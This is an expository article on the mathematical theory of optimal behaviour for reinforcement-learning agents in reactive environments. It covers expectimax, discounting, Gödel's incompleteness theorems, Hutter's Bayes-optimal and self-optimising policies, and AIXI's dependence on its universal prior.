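# Optimal policies for agents in reactive environments and what self-improving agents must prove

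## Agents, reactive environments and the meaning of optimal

An environment is reactive when an agent's actions change its later observations and rewards. A chess opponent and a road full of other drivers are reactive, but the night sky is not reactive to an astronomer who only watches it. The study of optimal behaviour in reactive environments belongs partly to decision theory and partly to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence research that deals with agents learning from numerical rewards. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and the basic problem is to find the policy with the highest expected reward and to work out what resources finding it requires. A related body of theory deals with agents that can rewrite their own programs and what they must establish before a rewrite makes sense. Nearly all the results are theorems about idealised agents, several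 of which could not run on any real computer.

### The agent model

At each time step, the agent emits an action and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data sent over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

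In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who built much of the theory, models the agent and environment as two machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot inspect. The setup is symmetric except for the reward.

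The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. A policy maps every possible history to the next action, or to a probability for each action if the agent may randomise. An environment assigns a probability to every possible next percept, given the history and the action the agent has just taken. This probability is written ν(e | h, a), where h is the history, a is the action, e is the percept and the Greek letter ν is the environment. An action may affect the probabilities of later percepts but not of earlier ones. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), who built a practical agent on this model in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, follow Hutter in calling this the chronological condition.

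Because the probabilities may depend on the entire history, the definition covers far more than the environments studied in most reinforcement learning research. In a multi-armed bandit, in effect a row of slot machines, the next reward depends only on the lever just pulled. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest action and observation. The general model has neither restriction, so an action taken a million steps ago may still affect the next percept.

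The theory assumes that actions and percepts come from finite sets and that rewards are bounded, usually between 0 and 1. These assumptions are mild. The theory also makes a stronger assumption, that the agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model and grants that it suits a program playing Go much better than a machine in the physical world, whose hardware is part of the environment. The assumption fits even less well when an agent can rewrite its program, because its actions can then change the agent itself.

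### Predicting and acting

Machine learning mostly deals with passive tasks. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis with demonstration software for general reinforcement learning, lists regression, classification, prediction and clustering as examples, and notes that in the usual set-up data arrive independently from a fixed source. A weather forecaster is in roughly this position. If she predicts rain and the sun shines, she still sees the sun and can correct her method, because her forecast affects neither the weather nor which weather she observes.

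An agent's actions affect what data it gets. Someone who always eats at the same restaurant learns a lot about its food and nothing about the place next door. Leike makes this precise. Under suitable conditions, an agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it never takes may stay wrong. The agent may therefore underrate a better policy, avoid it, and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. Trying everything isn't safe either, because general environments can contain traps, and an agent that discovers a trap by stepping into it may be unable to escape.

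### Value and horizon

The value of a policy is the total future reward that an agent following it can expect. For a fixed lifetime of m steps, the value at step t, after history h, is

V(h) = E[ rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₘ | h ],

where E denotes the average over all futures that the policy and the environment can jointly produce, each weighted by its probability. A policy is optimal in an environment if, after every history, no other policy has a higher value there.

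Whether an action is optimal depends on the environment, the reward and how the agent weighs time. Suppose an agent has two steps left. Action A gives a reward of 1 now and 0 at the next step. Action B gives 0 now, and at the next step it gives 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. The value of A is 1 and the value of B is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so B is optimal. If the agent had only one step left, A would be optimal, because its value would be 1 and B's would be 0. If the agent has two steps but counts a reward at the second step as only a fraction γ of the same reward now, the value of B is 1.6γ, which exceeds 1 only when γ is above 0.625.

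If an agent has a fixed lifetime, somebody must choose its length, and the optimal policy depends on that choice. Hutter warns in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that a horizon that recedes as the agent ages, for instance as the square of the current step, can produce very poor performance. Such an agent may always find it worthwhile to postpone its reward a little longer. With no horizon at all, the sum of rewards can be infinite, and two policies that both earn an infinite amount are hard to rank.

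Discounting is the usual repair. Each step t gets a weight γₜ, zero or positive, and the weights have a finite sum. With Γₜ for the sum of all weights from step t onwards, the discounted value is

V(h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | h ].

Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value on the same scale as a single reward. A fixed lifetime is the special case where the weights are equal up to step m and zero after it. Each weight is fixed for a given time step, however far away that step is, so the agent's relative weighting of two future rewards never changes.

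The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry nearly all of the remaining weight. Leike defines it, for a tolerance ε, as the smallest k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ is at most ε. Under geometric discounting, where γₜ is the t-th power of a constant γ, the horizon does not depend on the agent's age. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it is always 459 steps. If instead γₜ = 1/t², the horizon at the same tolerance is roughly 99 times the current step, which is about a thousand steps at step 10 and about a hundred thousand at step 1,000. This matters for learning because an agent whose horizon never grows has only a fixed number of future steps in which the benefits of an experiment can make up for the reward lost by running it.

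The effective horizon also turns an infinite planning problem into a finite one. Leike proves that ignoring all steps from m onwards changes the value of any policy by at most Γₘ/Γₜ, because rewards never exceed 1 and the ignored steps carry only that share of the weight. An agent that plans only as far as the effective horizon therefore misjudges a policy's value by at most ε.

### Expectimax

In the two-step example nothing depended on the agent's second action. Normally each step brings a new choice, and by then the agent will have seen more. The formula that handles this alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts, hence its name, expectimax. From the first step, with a lifetime of m, the best achievable value is

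V* = max(a₁) Σ(e₁) max(a₂) Σ(e₂) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (r₁ + … + rₘ) · ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

Here max(a₁) is the maximum over all possible first actions, Σ(e₁) is the sum over all possible first percepts, and the last factor is the probability of the whole percept sequence given the actions. The optimal first action is the one that gives the outermost maximum. Hutter stresses that the operations must be in chronological order, because each percept depends on the actions before it and each action may depend on the percepts before it.

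Extending the example shows why the order of maximisations and averages matters. Suppose action B is followed by a light that shows left or right with equal probability. The agent then chooses left or right, and has its 80 per cent chance of winning 2 only if its choice matches the light. The correct calculation still gives 1.6 for B, because the agent sees the light before it chooses. Moving both maximisations to the front means fixing a plan in advance, such as "B, then left", which matches the light half the time and is worth only 0.8. The agent therefore prefers A, which is worth 1, and loses 0.6 in expectation. Moving the averages to the front instead overestimates what the agent can achieve, because it assumes the agent learns whether B would win before choosing its first action. The agent would then take B in the favourable 80 per cent of cases and A in the rest, for a value of 0.8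 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, which no policy can achieve in the actual environment.

In practice one evaluates the formula from the inside out, starting with the last step, where the best action is the one with the highest expected reward. At each earlier step, the best action is the one with the highest sum of expected immediate reward and expected value of what follows. This recursion is the Bellman equation of decision theory. *AIXIjs*, an online introduction to the field by Aslanides, describes expectimax as an extension of minimax, familiar from chess programs, to environments with chance, where an average over percepts replaces the opponent's best reply. If there are finitely many choices, rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite sum, at least one optimal policy exists that needs no randomness. Several policies may tie for the best value, and the agent can follow any of them.

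### The price of brute force

Each step multiplies the number of branches by the number of actions times the number of percepts. With two of each, a lifetime of 20 steps gives 4^20 branches, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that handled a million branches a second would need almost thirteen days. For 40 steps, it would need about 38 billion years.

Expectimax still takes far less computation than comparing whole policies one by one. In the 20-step case, a policy must specify an action for each of 1,048,575 possible percept sequences, and the number of different policies has more than 315,000 digits. Working backwards avoids comparing them all because the best continuation after one history does not depend on what the agent would have done after another.

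Real problems are much larger, even when the model is perfect. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a platform for testing agents on Atari 2600 games, lets a planner use the game emulator as its model. With 18 actions available in each frame and 60 frames a second, an exhaustive search one second ahead would take 18^60 simulation steps, about 10^75. Breadth-first search with a budget of 100,000 simulation steps per frame could look only about a third of a second ahead. That was often enough to avoid dying and to collect nearby rewards, but in the game Seaquest the player has to pick up a swimmer and surface before running out of air, which requires planning far beyond one second. Sampling methods do better. Veness and colleagues replace the full tree with a random selection of futures, concentrated on promising actions, and the resulting estimates approach the true values given enough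 time.

### Where the difficulties begin

In principle, if the environment is known and computable, and if actions, percepts and lifetime are finite, a program can find the optimal action by working through every branch, as Hutter points out. In his 2003 overview he remarks that assuming a fully known deterministic environment "has trivialized everything". Without that assumption, the remaining difficulties are that the agent does not know its environment and has limited computing time.

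Playing chess and driving a car are different kinds of problem. Hutter observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, because the rules fix the whole game tree, but would not do the same for driving, because nobody can write down the environment in which a car drives. Leike makes the same distinction between planning, where the true environment is given and only the computation is hard, and reinforcement learning, where the agent has to discover the environment while acting in it.

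The meaning of "optimal" also becomes unclear when an agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Suppose it knows only that it is in one of two. In the first, the left door leads to reward at every later step and the right door permanently leads to none; in the second, the doors are swapped. Each environment has an optimal policy, but no policy is optimal in both. The agent can weight the environments by its prior beliefs and maximise value in the resulting mixture, but the answer then depends on the weights. Leike deliberately leaves the general problem vague because the model doesn't determine how much reward an agent should give up in some environments to gain more in others.

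### Programs, proofs and Gödel's theorems

Much of the theory treats environments and agents as programs, and some agents act only on what they can prove, so a few ideas from logic are needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* informally describes an algorithm as a set of instructions that completes a task when some machine carries them out. A program is such a set of instructions written in a definite language, and a Turing machine is the simple abstract computer that Alan Turing introduced to study what programs can do at all. De Mol (2025), in *Notes to Turing Machines*, traces Turing's universal machine to the idea that a program can itself be data for a machine to read. A universal machine takes a description of any program, together with an input, and produces whatever that program would produce. Given an environment's program and a list of actions, it returns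 percepts. Every computable environment can therefore be written as a string of bits with a definite length, and an agent could in principle read and overwrite its own program.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can apply. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so checking a proof is routine. Finding one is harder. A program can generate all proofs one after another, and it will eventually reach a proof of any statement that has one. If the statement has no proof, the search may never end, and the time already spent searching never shows whether a proof exists.

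A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can prove false statements.

Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems limit what formal systems can prove. By the first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* formulates it with a later improvement by J. Barkley Rosser, any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic leaves some statements of its own language undecided: it proves neither them nor their negations. The proof begins by coding formulas and proofs as numbers, so that statements about provability become statements about arithmetic. Gödel then constructed a sentence G for which the system can prove that G holds if and only if the system does not prove G. Suppose the system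 did prove G. A proof is a finite object that can be checked, so the system would also prove that G is provable, and from this it would follow that G is false. The system would then have proved both G and its negation. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, which makes G true. (Showing that the system cannot refute G either takes a slightly stronger assumption, which Rosser removed by using a different sentence.)

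By the second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The argument above can be carried out inside the system, so the system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

Both theorems are about what a particular system can derive. A statement that one system leaves open may have an easy proof in a stronger one, so neither theorem shows that some truths are beyond all proof. The theorems also don't cover every formal system. Arithmetic with addition alone, for example, is complete, and a program can decide every statement in it. But any system strong enough for reasoning about programs in general contains the arithmetic that the theorems require.

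The second theorem also yields an example of a system that is consistent but unsound. If F is a consistent system, it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "F is inconsistent" contradicts nothing that F proves. The enlarged system is therefore consistent, even though its new axiom is false. A program that relied on this system would accept a false statement about proofs and never derive a contradiction that revealed the error. A sound system also cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true, because that would include a proof of its own consistency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so the grounds for trusting its axioms have to come from outside the system.

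## Hutter's Bayes-optimal policy for a given class of environments

An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can maximise value in a mixture of the possible environments, weighted by its prior beliefs. In 2002 Hutter asked whether any other policy does better than this one in every environment, and how close its reward comes to that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start.

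Hutter assumes that the agent has a finite or countably infinite class of candidate environments and that the true environment belongs to it. The candidates may be any environments the general agent model allows, and computing time is unlimited.

### Mixtures and the linearity of value

Each environment ν in the class gets a weight w(ν). All the weights are positive and they add up to 1, so w(ν) can serve as the agent's prior degree of belief that ν is the true environment. The mixture, ξ, gives every percept sequence the weighted average of the probabilities it has in the candidates:

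ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ),

where the sum runs over the class. The mixture is itself an environment, so expectimax works on it unchanged. Write B for the policy that comes out. It is the Bayes-optimal policy for these weights.

The weights in the formula are fixed, but the agent still learns. After a history h, the weight of ν becomes w(ν) · ν(h)/ξ(h), where ν(h) and ξ(h) are the probabilities of the percepts in h given its actions. Suppose two environments start with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the first percept has probability 0.1 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second. Its probability in the mixture is 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42, and the second environment's weight rises to 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86. Expectimax looks ahead through all possible histories, so it already accounts for such changes of belief. B therefore experiments whenever it expects the information to increase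 later reward by more than the reward it gives up to get it. B needs no separate rule for exploration, though its expectations may lead it to explore too little.

Nearly everything in the paper follows from one property of the mixture. Write V(π, ν) for the value of policy π in environment ν from the first step. This value is a sum over percept sequences, each contributing its total reward times its probability. In the mixture each probability is a weighted sum, and changing the order of the two sums gives

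V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν).

The value of a fixed policy in the mixture ξ is thus the weighted average of its values in the candidate environments ν. The best achievable value, V*, satisfies only the inequality V*(ξ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · V*(ν), because the sum uses a separate optimal policy for each environment, while V*(ξ) uses a single policy for all of them.

### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proves that B is Pareto optimal. Suppose another policy π did at least as well as B in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Since every environment has positive weight, the weighted sum of π's values would be strictly larger than B's. By linearity, these sums are the policies' values in the mixture ξ, so V(π, ξ) > V(B, ξ), which contradicts the fact that B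 has the highest value in ξ. The weights must be positive because B could do badly in an environment of weight zero without lowering its value in the mixture.

Hutter treats Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for a good agent and no more than that. (In the class of all computable environments every policy meets it, as Leike later proved.) In practice one might happily accept a small loss in a few environments for a large gain in many others, and Pareto optimality doesn't exclude a rival that offers such a trade. Hutter's stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality, limits these trades. For every rival π,

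Σ w(ν) · [V(B, ν) − V(π, ν)] ≥ 0.

This again follows from linearity, since the left-hand side equals V(B, ξ) − V(π, ξ). When gains and losses are weighted by environment, the rival's total gain cannot exceed its total loss. If the rival loses only in environment λ, by d, its gain in another environment η is at most d · w(λ)/w(η).

How much this guarantees depends on the weights. If λ has weight 0.5 and η has weight 0.01, a rival policy that earns 1 unit less reward than B in λ might earn as much as 50 units more in η. For a given loss elsewhere, a rival can therefore outperform B by much more in environments with low weight than in those with high weight. Leike also shows that a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest value in the mixture from the first step. The property therefore restates Bayes optimality and gives no independent reason to trust the weights.

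### The self-optimising theorem

A policy can be unbeatable in both of these senses and still earn little in the true environment. Hutter's main theorem gives a condition under which B does well there. Suppose there is a policy for each lifetime m such that, in every environment of the class, the average reward per step approaches the best possible average as m grows. Hutter calls such policies self-optimising, and by the theorem B is then self-optimising too. Self-optimising policies must obviously exist for B to be one, but it is surprising that their existence is also sufficient.

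The proof rests on a lemma about shortfalls. The shortfall of a policy in ν is V*(ν) minus the policy's value there, so it is never negative. Take any rival π and let Δ be its weighted total shortfall, Σ w(ν) · [V*(ν) − V(π, ν)]. Then, for every environment ν in the class,

V*(ν) − V(B, ν) ≤ Δ / w(ν).

B's shortfall in ν, multiplied by w(ν), is one term of B's weighted total shortfall. The other terms are not negative, so this term is at most the total. The total is at most Δ, because B has the highest weighted sum of values and the optimal values V* are the same for both policies. Dividing by w(ν) gives the lemma.

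Suppose the rival is self-optimising, so that its shortfall per step tends to zero in each environment. If the class is finite, the weighted total per step also tends to zero. If the class is infinite, then for any ε > 0 we can choose a finite group of environments that holds all but a fraction ε of the weight. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the environments outside the group add at most ε to the total. Because the group is finite, the shortfalls per step inside it are all below ε once m is large enough, so the total is at most 2ε. By the lemma, B's shortfall per step is at most this total divided by the weight of the true environment. That weight is a fixed positive number, so B's shortfall per step tends to zero too.

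The division by w(ν) can make the bound very loose. Consider a simplified version of an example from Hutter's overview. A lock has 1,000 possible codes, each with weight 1/1,000. The agent enters one code per step, earning 1 whenever it enters the right code and 0 otherwise. A rival that tries the codes in order and then repeats the right one loses between 0 and 999 units, or 499.5 on average. The lemma therefore bounds B's shortfall only at 499,500, although B, given a long enough lifetime, never repeats a failed code and loses at most 999. Both figures approach zero when divided by an ever longer lifetime, which is enough for the theorem, but the theorem gives little idea of how an agent performs within a realistic lifetime.

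The theorem also has a weakness that Hutter calls unattractive. B depends on the lifetime m, so the theorem compares a different policy for each m and does not describe one agent that improves as it gets older.

### A class in which no policy does well

The earlier example of the two doors shows what happens when the condition fails. Hutter used an example of this kind, which he called "Heaven&Hell", in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), two years before he published the theorem. In the first environment, action α (the left door) gives reward 1 forever and β gives 0; in the second, the rewards are swapped.

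Let the weights be 0.6 and 0.4. Over a lifetime of m steps, the expected total reward under the mixture is 0.6m for α and 0.4m for β, so B takes α. If the second environment is the true one, B earns nothing, while an agent that knew the environment would have earned m. The first reward is 0, which has probability zero in the first environment, so B's belief in the second environment immediately rises to 1 and stays there, but B can no longer earn any reward.

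Every other policy also does badly in at least one environment. A policy that takes α with probability p expects pm in the first environment and (1 − p)m in the second, so it expects at most m/2 in at least one of them. Different weights would only change which environment B does badly in. The lemma holds with equality here. With B itself as the rival, the weighted total shortfall is 0.4m, and dividing by 0.4 gives m, which is what B loses in the second environment.

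Hutter concludes that one should look for relative results of the form "if some policy has a desirable property, then B has it too". He argues that it makes no sense to blame B for failing at a task that no policy can solve. This is fair as a comparison between policies, but the theorem may guarantee nothing to someone who has to run B in a world with irreversible actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists Pareto optimality and self-optimisation as results for Bayesian agents in general, but adds that a badly chosen universal prior can stop AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

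### Traps and slow recoveries

To apply the theorem to a class, one must first show that the class admits a self-optimising policy. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, looked for conditions that guarantee such a policy exists. Their criterion differs slightly from that of the 2002 theorem. It applies to the long-run average reward that a single policy actually receives, with probability 1, rather than to the expected average over a lifetime fixed in advance.

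The environment should obviously contain no traps. Ryabko and Hutter call an environment recoverable if, after any finite history, some policy can still repeatedly come as close to the best long-run average reward as an optimal policy would have. Recoverability alone does not guarantee that the average stays that close, so the agent must also be able to recover quickly. After k bad actions, the reward it can never make up must be small compared with k, and the chance of a worse outcome must shrink fast enough, at a rate that does not depend on the history. They call such environments value-stable and prove that every countable class of them has a self-optimising policy.

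An endless row of slot machines shows the difference between recovering and recovering quickly. The first machine always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. An agent n machines past the first can always walk back, but this takes n steps. The environment is therefore recoverable but not value-stable. It would be value-stable if a single action took the agent back to the first machine from anywhere.

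Slow recovery can make learning impossible even without traps, as another of their examples shows. There are two actions, a and b. In the base environment, a always pays 1 and b always pays 0. In each of infinitely many variants, numbered s = 1, 2, 3, ..., b pays 2 once the agent has taken a at least s times and its longest run of b exceeds the number of times it has taken a. To keep ruling out variants, the agent has to keep interrupting a with runs of b as long as the number of times it has taken a so far. If it does this forever in the base environment, its average reward repeatedly falls to 1/2 or below, when it could have been 1. If it eventually stops, its average reward is at most 1 in some variant where 2 was possible. So no policy is self-optimising in the whole class.

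Removing the base environment makes the class learnable, because the agent can then keep testing, certain that b will eventually yield reward. Value-stability is therefore sufficient but not necessary for learnability, and Ryabko and Hutter leave open what condition would be both.

The class must also be small enough for a self-optimising policy to exist. An example of a class that is too large is the set of all infinite sequences of zeros and ones, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. Each sequence is value-stable, since an agent that knew the sequence could start predicting correctly at any time. But every deterministic policy errs at every step on some sequence, so none is self-optimising. This class is uncountable. Restricting it to computable sequences removes the difficulty, because the programs that compute sequences are countable.

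### Ergodic decision processes

Hutter's main example of a class that satisfies his condition is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the latest observation is the state, and Hutter calls the process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. With finitely many states, this means every state stays reachable, whatever the agent has done. Leike reserves "ergodic" for processes in which every policy gets from any state to any other, and calls Hutter's weaker condition "weakly communicating". Heaven and hell are also states in a Markov decision process, but that process is not ergodic because the agent cannot get from one to the other.

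To show that a self-optimising policy exists, Hutter constructs a crude one. It acts at random for a while, estimates the probability of every transition between states, and then follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. Because every state stays reachable, the random phase will eventually try every action in every state often enough to estimate these probabilities. If this phase lasts k steps out of m, it loses at most a share k/m of the total reward. The estimates have errors of order 1/√k, which cause a loss per step of the same order. Setting k to about m^(2/3) balances the two losses, at order m^(−1/3). In a lifetime of a million steps, the random phase would take 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent, and the estimation errors would also be 1 per cent, up to a constant factor.

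The constant can be enormous. Hutter's proof uses a lower bound on the chance that random actions lead to a given state within n − 1 steps, where n is the number of states. With ten states, two actions and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the bound is 0.05⁹, or about two in a trillion. In most processes the chance is far higher than this worst case, but the example shows that a guarantee about the limit does not ensure learning in a reasonable time.

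The theorem requires only that the crude policy exist, so B is self-optimising in every finite or countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes. The class might, for example, contain every ergodic process with rational transition probabilities, and these processes can approximate any other ergodic process arbitrarily closely. The result also covers bandit problems, since a bandit is a decision process with one state. When the class is finite, the gap between B's average reward and the optimum shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/3). B itself behaves quite differently from the crude policy. A mixture of Markov decision processes is not generally a Markov decision process, so B's action in a given state may depend on everything it has seen before.

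### Discounting and the growing horizon

Hutter uses discounting to remove the fixed lifetime. B is then a single policy, and the question is whether, as the agent grows older, B's discounted value after the history so far approaches the optimal value after that history. The lemma still holds with the updated weights in place of the prior ones. But the bound now divides by the current weight of the true environment μ, which is a problem because that weight might shrink towards zero.

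Hutter shows that if μ is the true environment, its weight stays above some positive number with probability 1. The ratio ξ(h)/μ(h), which is the prior weight of μ divided by its current weight, starts at 1, and its expected value at the next step is never higher than its present value. A non-negative quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so the weight cannot approach zero. The same property implies that the weight has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its prior value.

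Judging an agent by what it can still achieve changes what "self-optimising" means, because an agent can then satisfy the discounted criterion even after entering a trap. In the heaven-and-hell example, all policies have the same value within each environment after the first action, and an agent in hell is optimal because the best it can do is 0. Hutter thinks it fairer to count the first action as one wrong decision than as the loss of m rewards, since the agent had too little information to choose correctly.

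For ergodic decision processes, the discounted result also requires the effective horizon to grow without limit. The proof again uses a crude policy, which at step t ignores its history, explores for a while and then exploits what it has found. The exploration's share of the remaining weight must tend to zero as t grows. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.99, the next 100 steps carry about 63 per cent of the remaining weight, whatever the agent's age. With weights 1/t², 100 steps of exploration starting at step 10,000 carry about 1 per cent, and the share keeps falling for later starts. Hutter's formal condition is that γₜ₊₁/γₜ tends to 1.

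A two-armed bandit shows that B itself can fail without a growing horizon. The first arm always pays 0.6. The second always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the agent assigns probability 0.01 to its paying 1. One pull would reveal which. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99, a pull raises the expected discounted reward only if that probability exceeds about 0.015, so B never tries the second arm. If that arm in fact pays 1, B earns 0.4 less than it could at every step. With discount weights 1/t², the horizon grows over time, so the possible gain from a pull eventually outweighs the likely loss, and B tries the second arm at about step 300.

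### Which policy generates the history

The same bandit helps clarify a point that, according to Leike, has caused "great confusion". The discounted theorem compares values after a history, and some policy must have produced that history by acting in the true environment. Leike says Hutter's later book did not make clear which policy this was, and he restates the theorem to specify it. Let π be the policy that acts, and μ the true environment. Suppose some sequence of policies π₁, π₂, … is such that, on the histories π produces in μ, the value of πₜ at step t approaches the optimal value in every environment of the class. Then B's value in μ also approaches the optimal value on those histories.

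The theorem shows what B would achieve if it took over from π. It shows that B succeeds on its own only if the condition also holds for the histories B produces. In the geometrically discounted bandit, a policy that pulls the second arm at the first step then knows which environment it is in and can act optimally. B would also act optimally if it inherited that history. On its own, however, B never pulls that arm, and on the histories it produces no sequence of policies can approach the optimal value in both environments, because finding out which environment it is always forfeits a fixed share of the value. Hutter's 2002 paper notes that the conclusion holds for a given history of actions if the condition does, and that one usually has to prove the condition for all histories because B's own history is hard to characterise.

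This condition can be met in ergodic decision processes with a growing horizon, because the crude policy restarts its exploration at each step and doesn't need a good history. In larger classes, the condition can fail on B's own histories, which is one reason for later work on policies with added exploration.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, build this distinction into their definition of a self-optimising policy, which is relative to both a class of environments and a "historic policy" that produced the data. They prove that their agent, AIQI, can lack this property even when a self-optimising policy exists. AIQI has no model of its environment and learns to predict the return from each action directly. If it inherits data from another policy, it learns the returns its actions bring when that policy makes the later choices. Suppose the earlier policy often opened a box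 but usually walked away without taking the prize. AIQI would then predict a low return from opening the box, even though an agent that went on to take the prize would do well. B avoids this mistake because it uses the data to update its beliefs about the environment and then works out the best continuation.

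## AIXI and its dependence on the prior

Hutter's theorems don't specify which environments belong in the class or how much weight each should get. His AIXI agent specifies both. Its class contains every environment that a program can describe, and environments with shorter descriptions get more weight. This class includes both versions of heaven and hell, so it has no self-optimising policy and the self-optimising theorem doesn't apply. Between 2010 and 2015, Laurent Orseau, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that little can be guaranteed in its place.

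### The universal prior

Fix a universal machine. The Kolmogorov complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν on this machine. AIXI gives ν the weight 2^−K(ν), so an environment with a 10-bit description has weight 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has weight of about one in a million. The mixture is

ξ = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν,

and AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for ξ. Ray Solomonoff introduced this kind of prior in 1964 for predicting sequences, and Hutter extended it to agents that act.

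Choosing a program's bits by coin flips leads to the same prior. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n, so short programs dominate. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives this as a reason to accept the prior. Every machine fed random bits defines a probability distribution of the required kind, and every such distribution arises from some machine, up to a bounded factor.

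Here, a program "describes" an environment if it approximates the environment's probabilities from below. It need not give a bound on the error, and the probabilities may add up to less than 1. One can read the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, though Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, treat it mainly as a technical device. This loose definition is useful because it makes the mixture ξ itself a member of the class.

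Leike and Hutter call a prior universal if it gives every environment in the class positive weight. The shortest description of an environment depends on the universal machine that reads it, so each machine has its own prior and its own AIXI.

### What AIXI learns

The universal prior works well for passive prediction. Suppose a program generates an infinite sequence of bits, and a predictor always guesses the bit that is more probable under the mixture. Whenever the guess is wrong, the actual bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability never falls below 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program for the sequence, so the predictor makes at most K errors.

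For an agent that acts, Leike proves a weaker result. When any policy π acts in any environment μ in the class, the value of π in the mixture, given the history so far, converges with probability 1 to its true value in μ. The proof again uses the bound that the mixture assigns every history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ assigns it. This bound implies that the mixture's predictions about everything that will happen under π converge to the true probabilities.

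The theorem holds for AIXI's own policy, so AIXI's estimate of that policy's value eventually becomes accurate. But the theorem guarantees nothing about actions AIXI never takes, and Orseau uses this to prove that AIXI can stay below the optimum forever.

### Good enough for ever

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) recounts Hutter's earlier conjecture that AIXI's average shortfall from the optimal value would tend to zero in every computable environment. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, disproved this for AIXI and for Bayes-optimal agents with any fixed prior over the class of computable environments. In Leike's formulation, for every such agent there is a computable environment in which its value stays exactly 1/2 below the optimum from some step onwards.

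The proof starts from an environment μ with two actions. The familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. The exploratory action sends the agent down a corridor that gives no reward and eventually leads back to the start. The later the agent enters, the longer the corridor, and a corridor entered at step t takes up all but 1/t of the remaining discount weight. An agent that enters at step 1,000 can therefore expect a value of at most 0.001, instead of the 0.5 it would have got from the familiar action.

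Suppose AIXI kept entering the corridor forever. Its estimate of its own value converges to the true value, so the estimate at each entry would have to get closer and closer to zero. But because μ is deterministic, μ's weight never falls below its prior weight w(μ) while AIXI acts in μ, so AIXI always expects at least w(μ)/2 from sticking to the familiar action. If w(μ) is 1/1,000, for example, the estimate cannot fall below 0.0005. AIXI must therefore eventually stop entering the corridor.

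Now take a second environment that is identical until after AIXI last tries the exploratory action, when that action starts to give a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI takes only the familiar action from then on, so it receives the same percepts and behaves the same way in both environments. It gets a reward of 1/2 per step forever, when it could get 1, even though it always correctly predicts that the familiar action will give 1/2. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

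It may still be sensible to stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives a small Bayesian example in which exploring at the start is better than never exploring. But once the agent has explored at step 100, another attempt is so unlikely to help that it isn't worth the reward the agent would give up. Exploration can also be dangerous. No other policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, so Orseau's theorem shows that AIXI will miss some opportunities, but not that it chooses badly given the probabilities it assigns. A stronger objection is that those probabilities come from the prior, and some universal priors are absurd.

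### A machine that scrambles actions

Leike and Hutter's first absurd prior applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. An ordinary universal machine U can be modified into another, U′, on which every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step. U′ flips the agent's action at each step whose bit is 1 before passing it to the rest of the program. U′ is still universal, because it behaves exactly like U when the extra bits are all 0.

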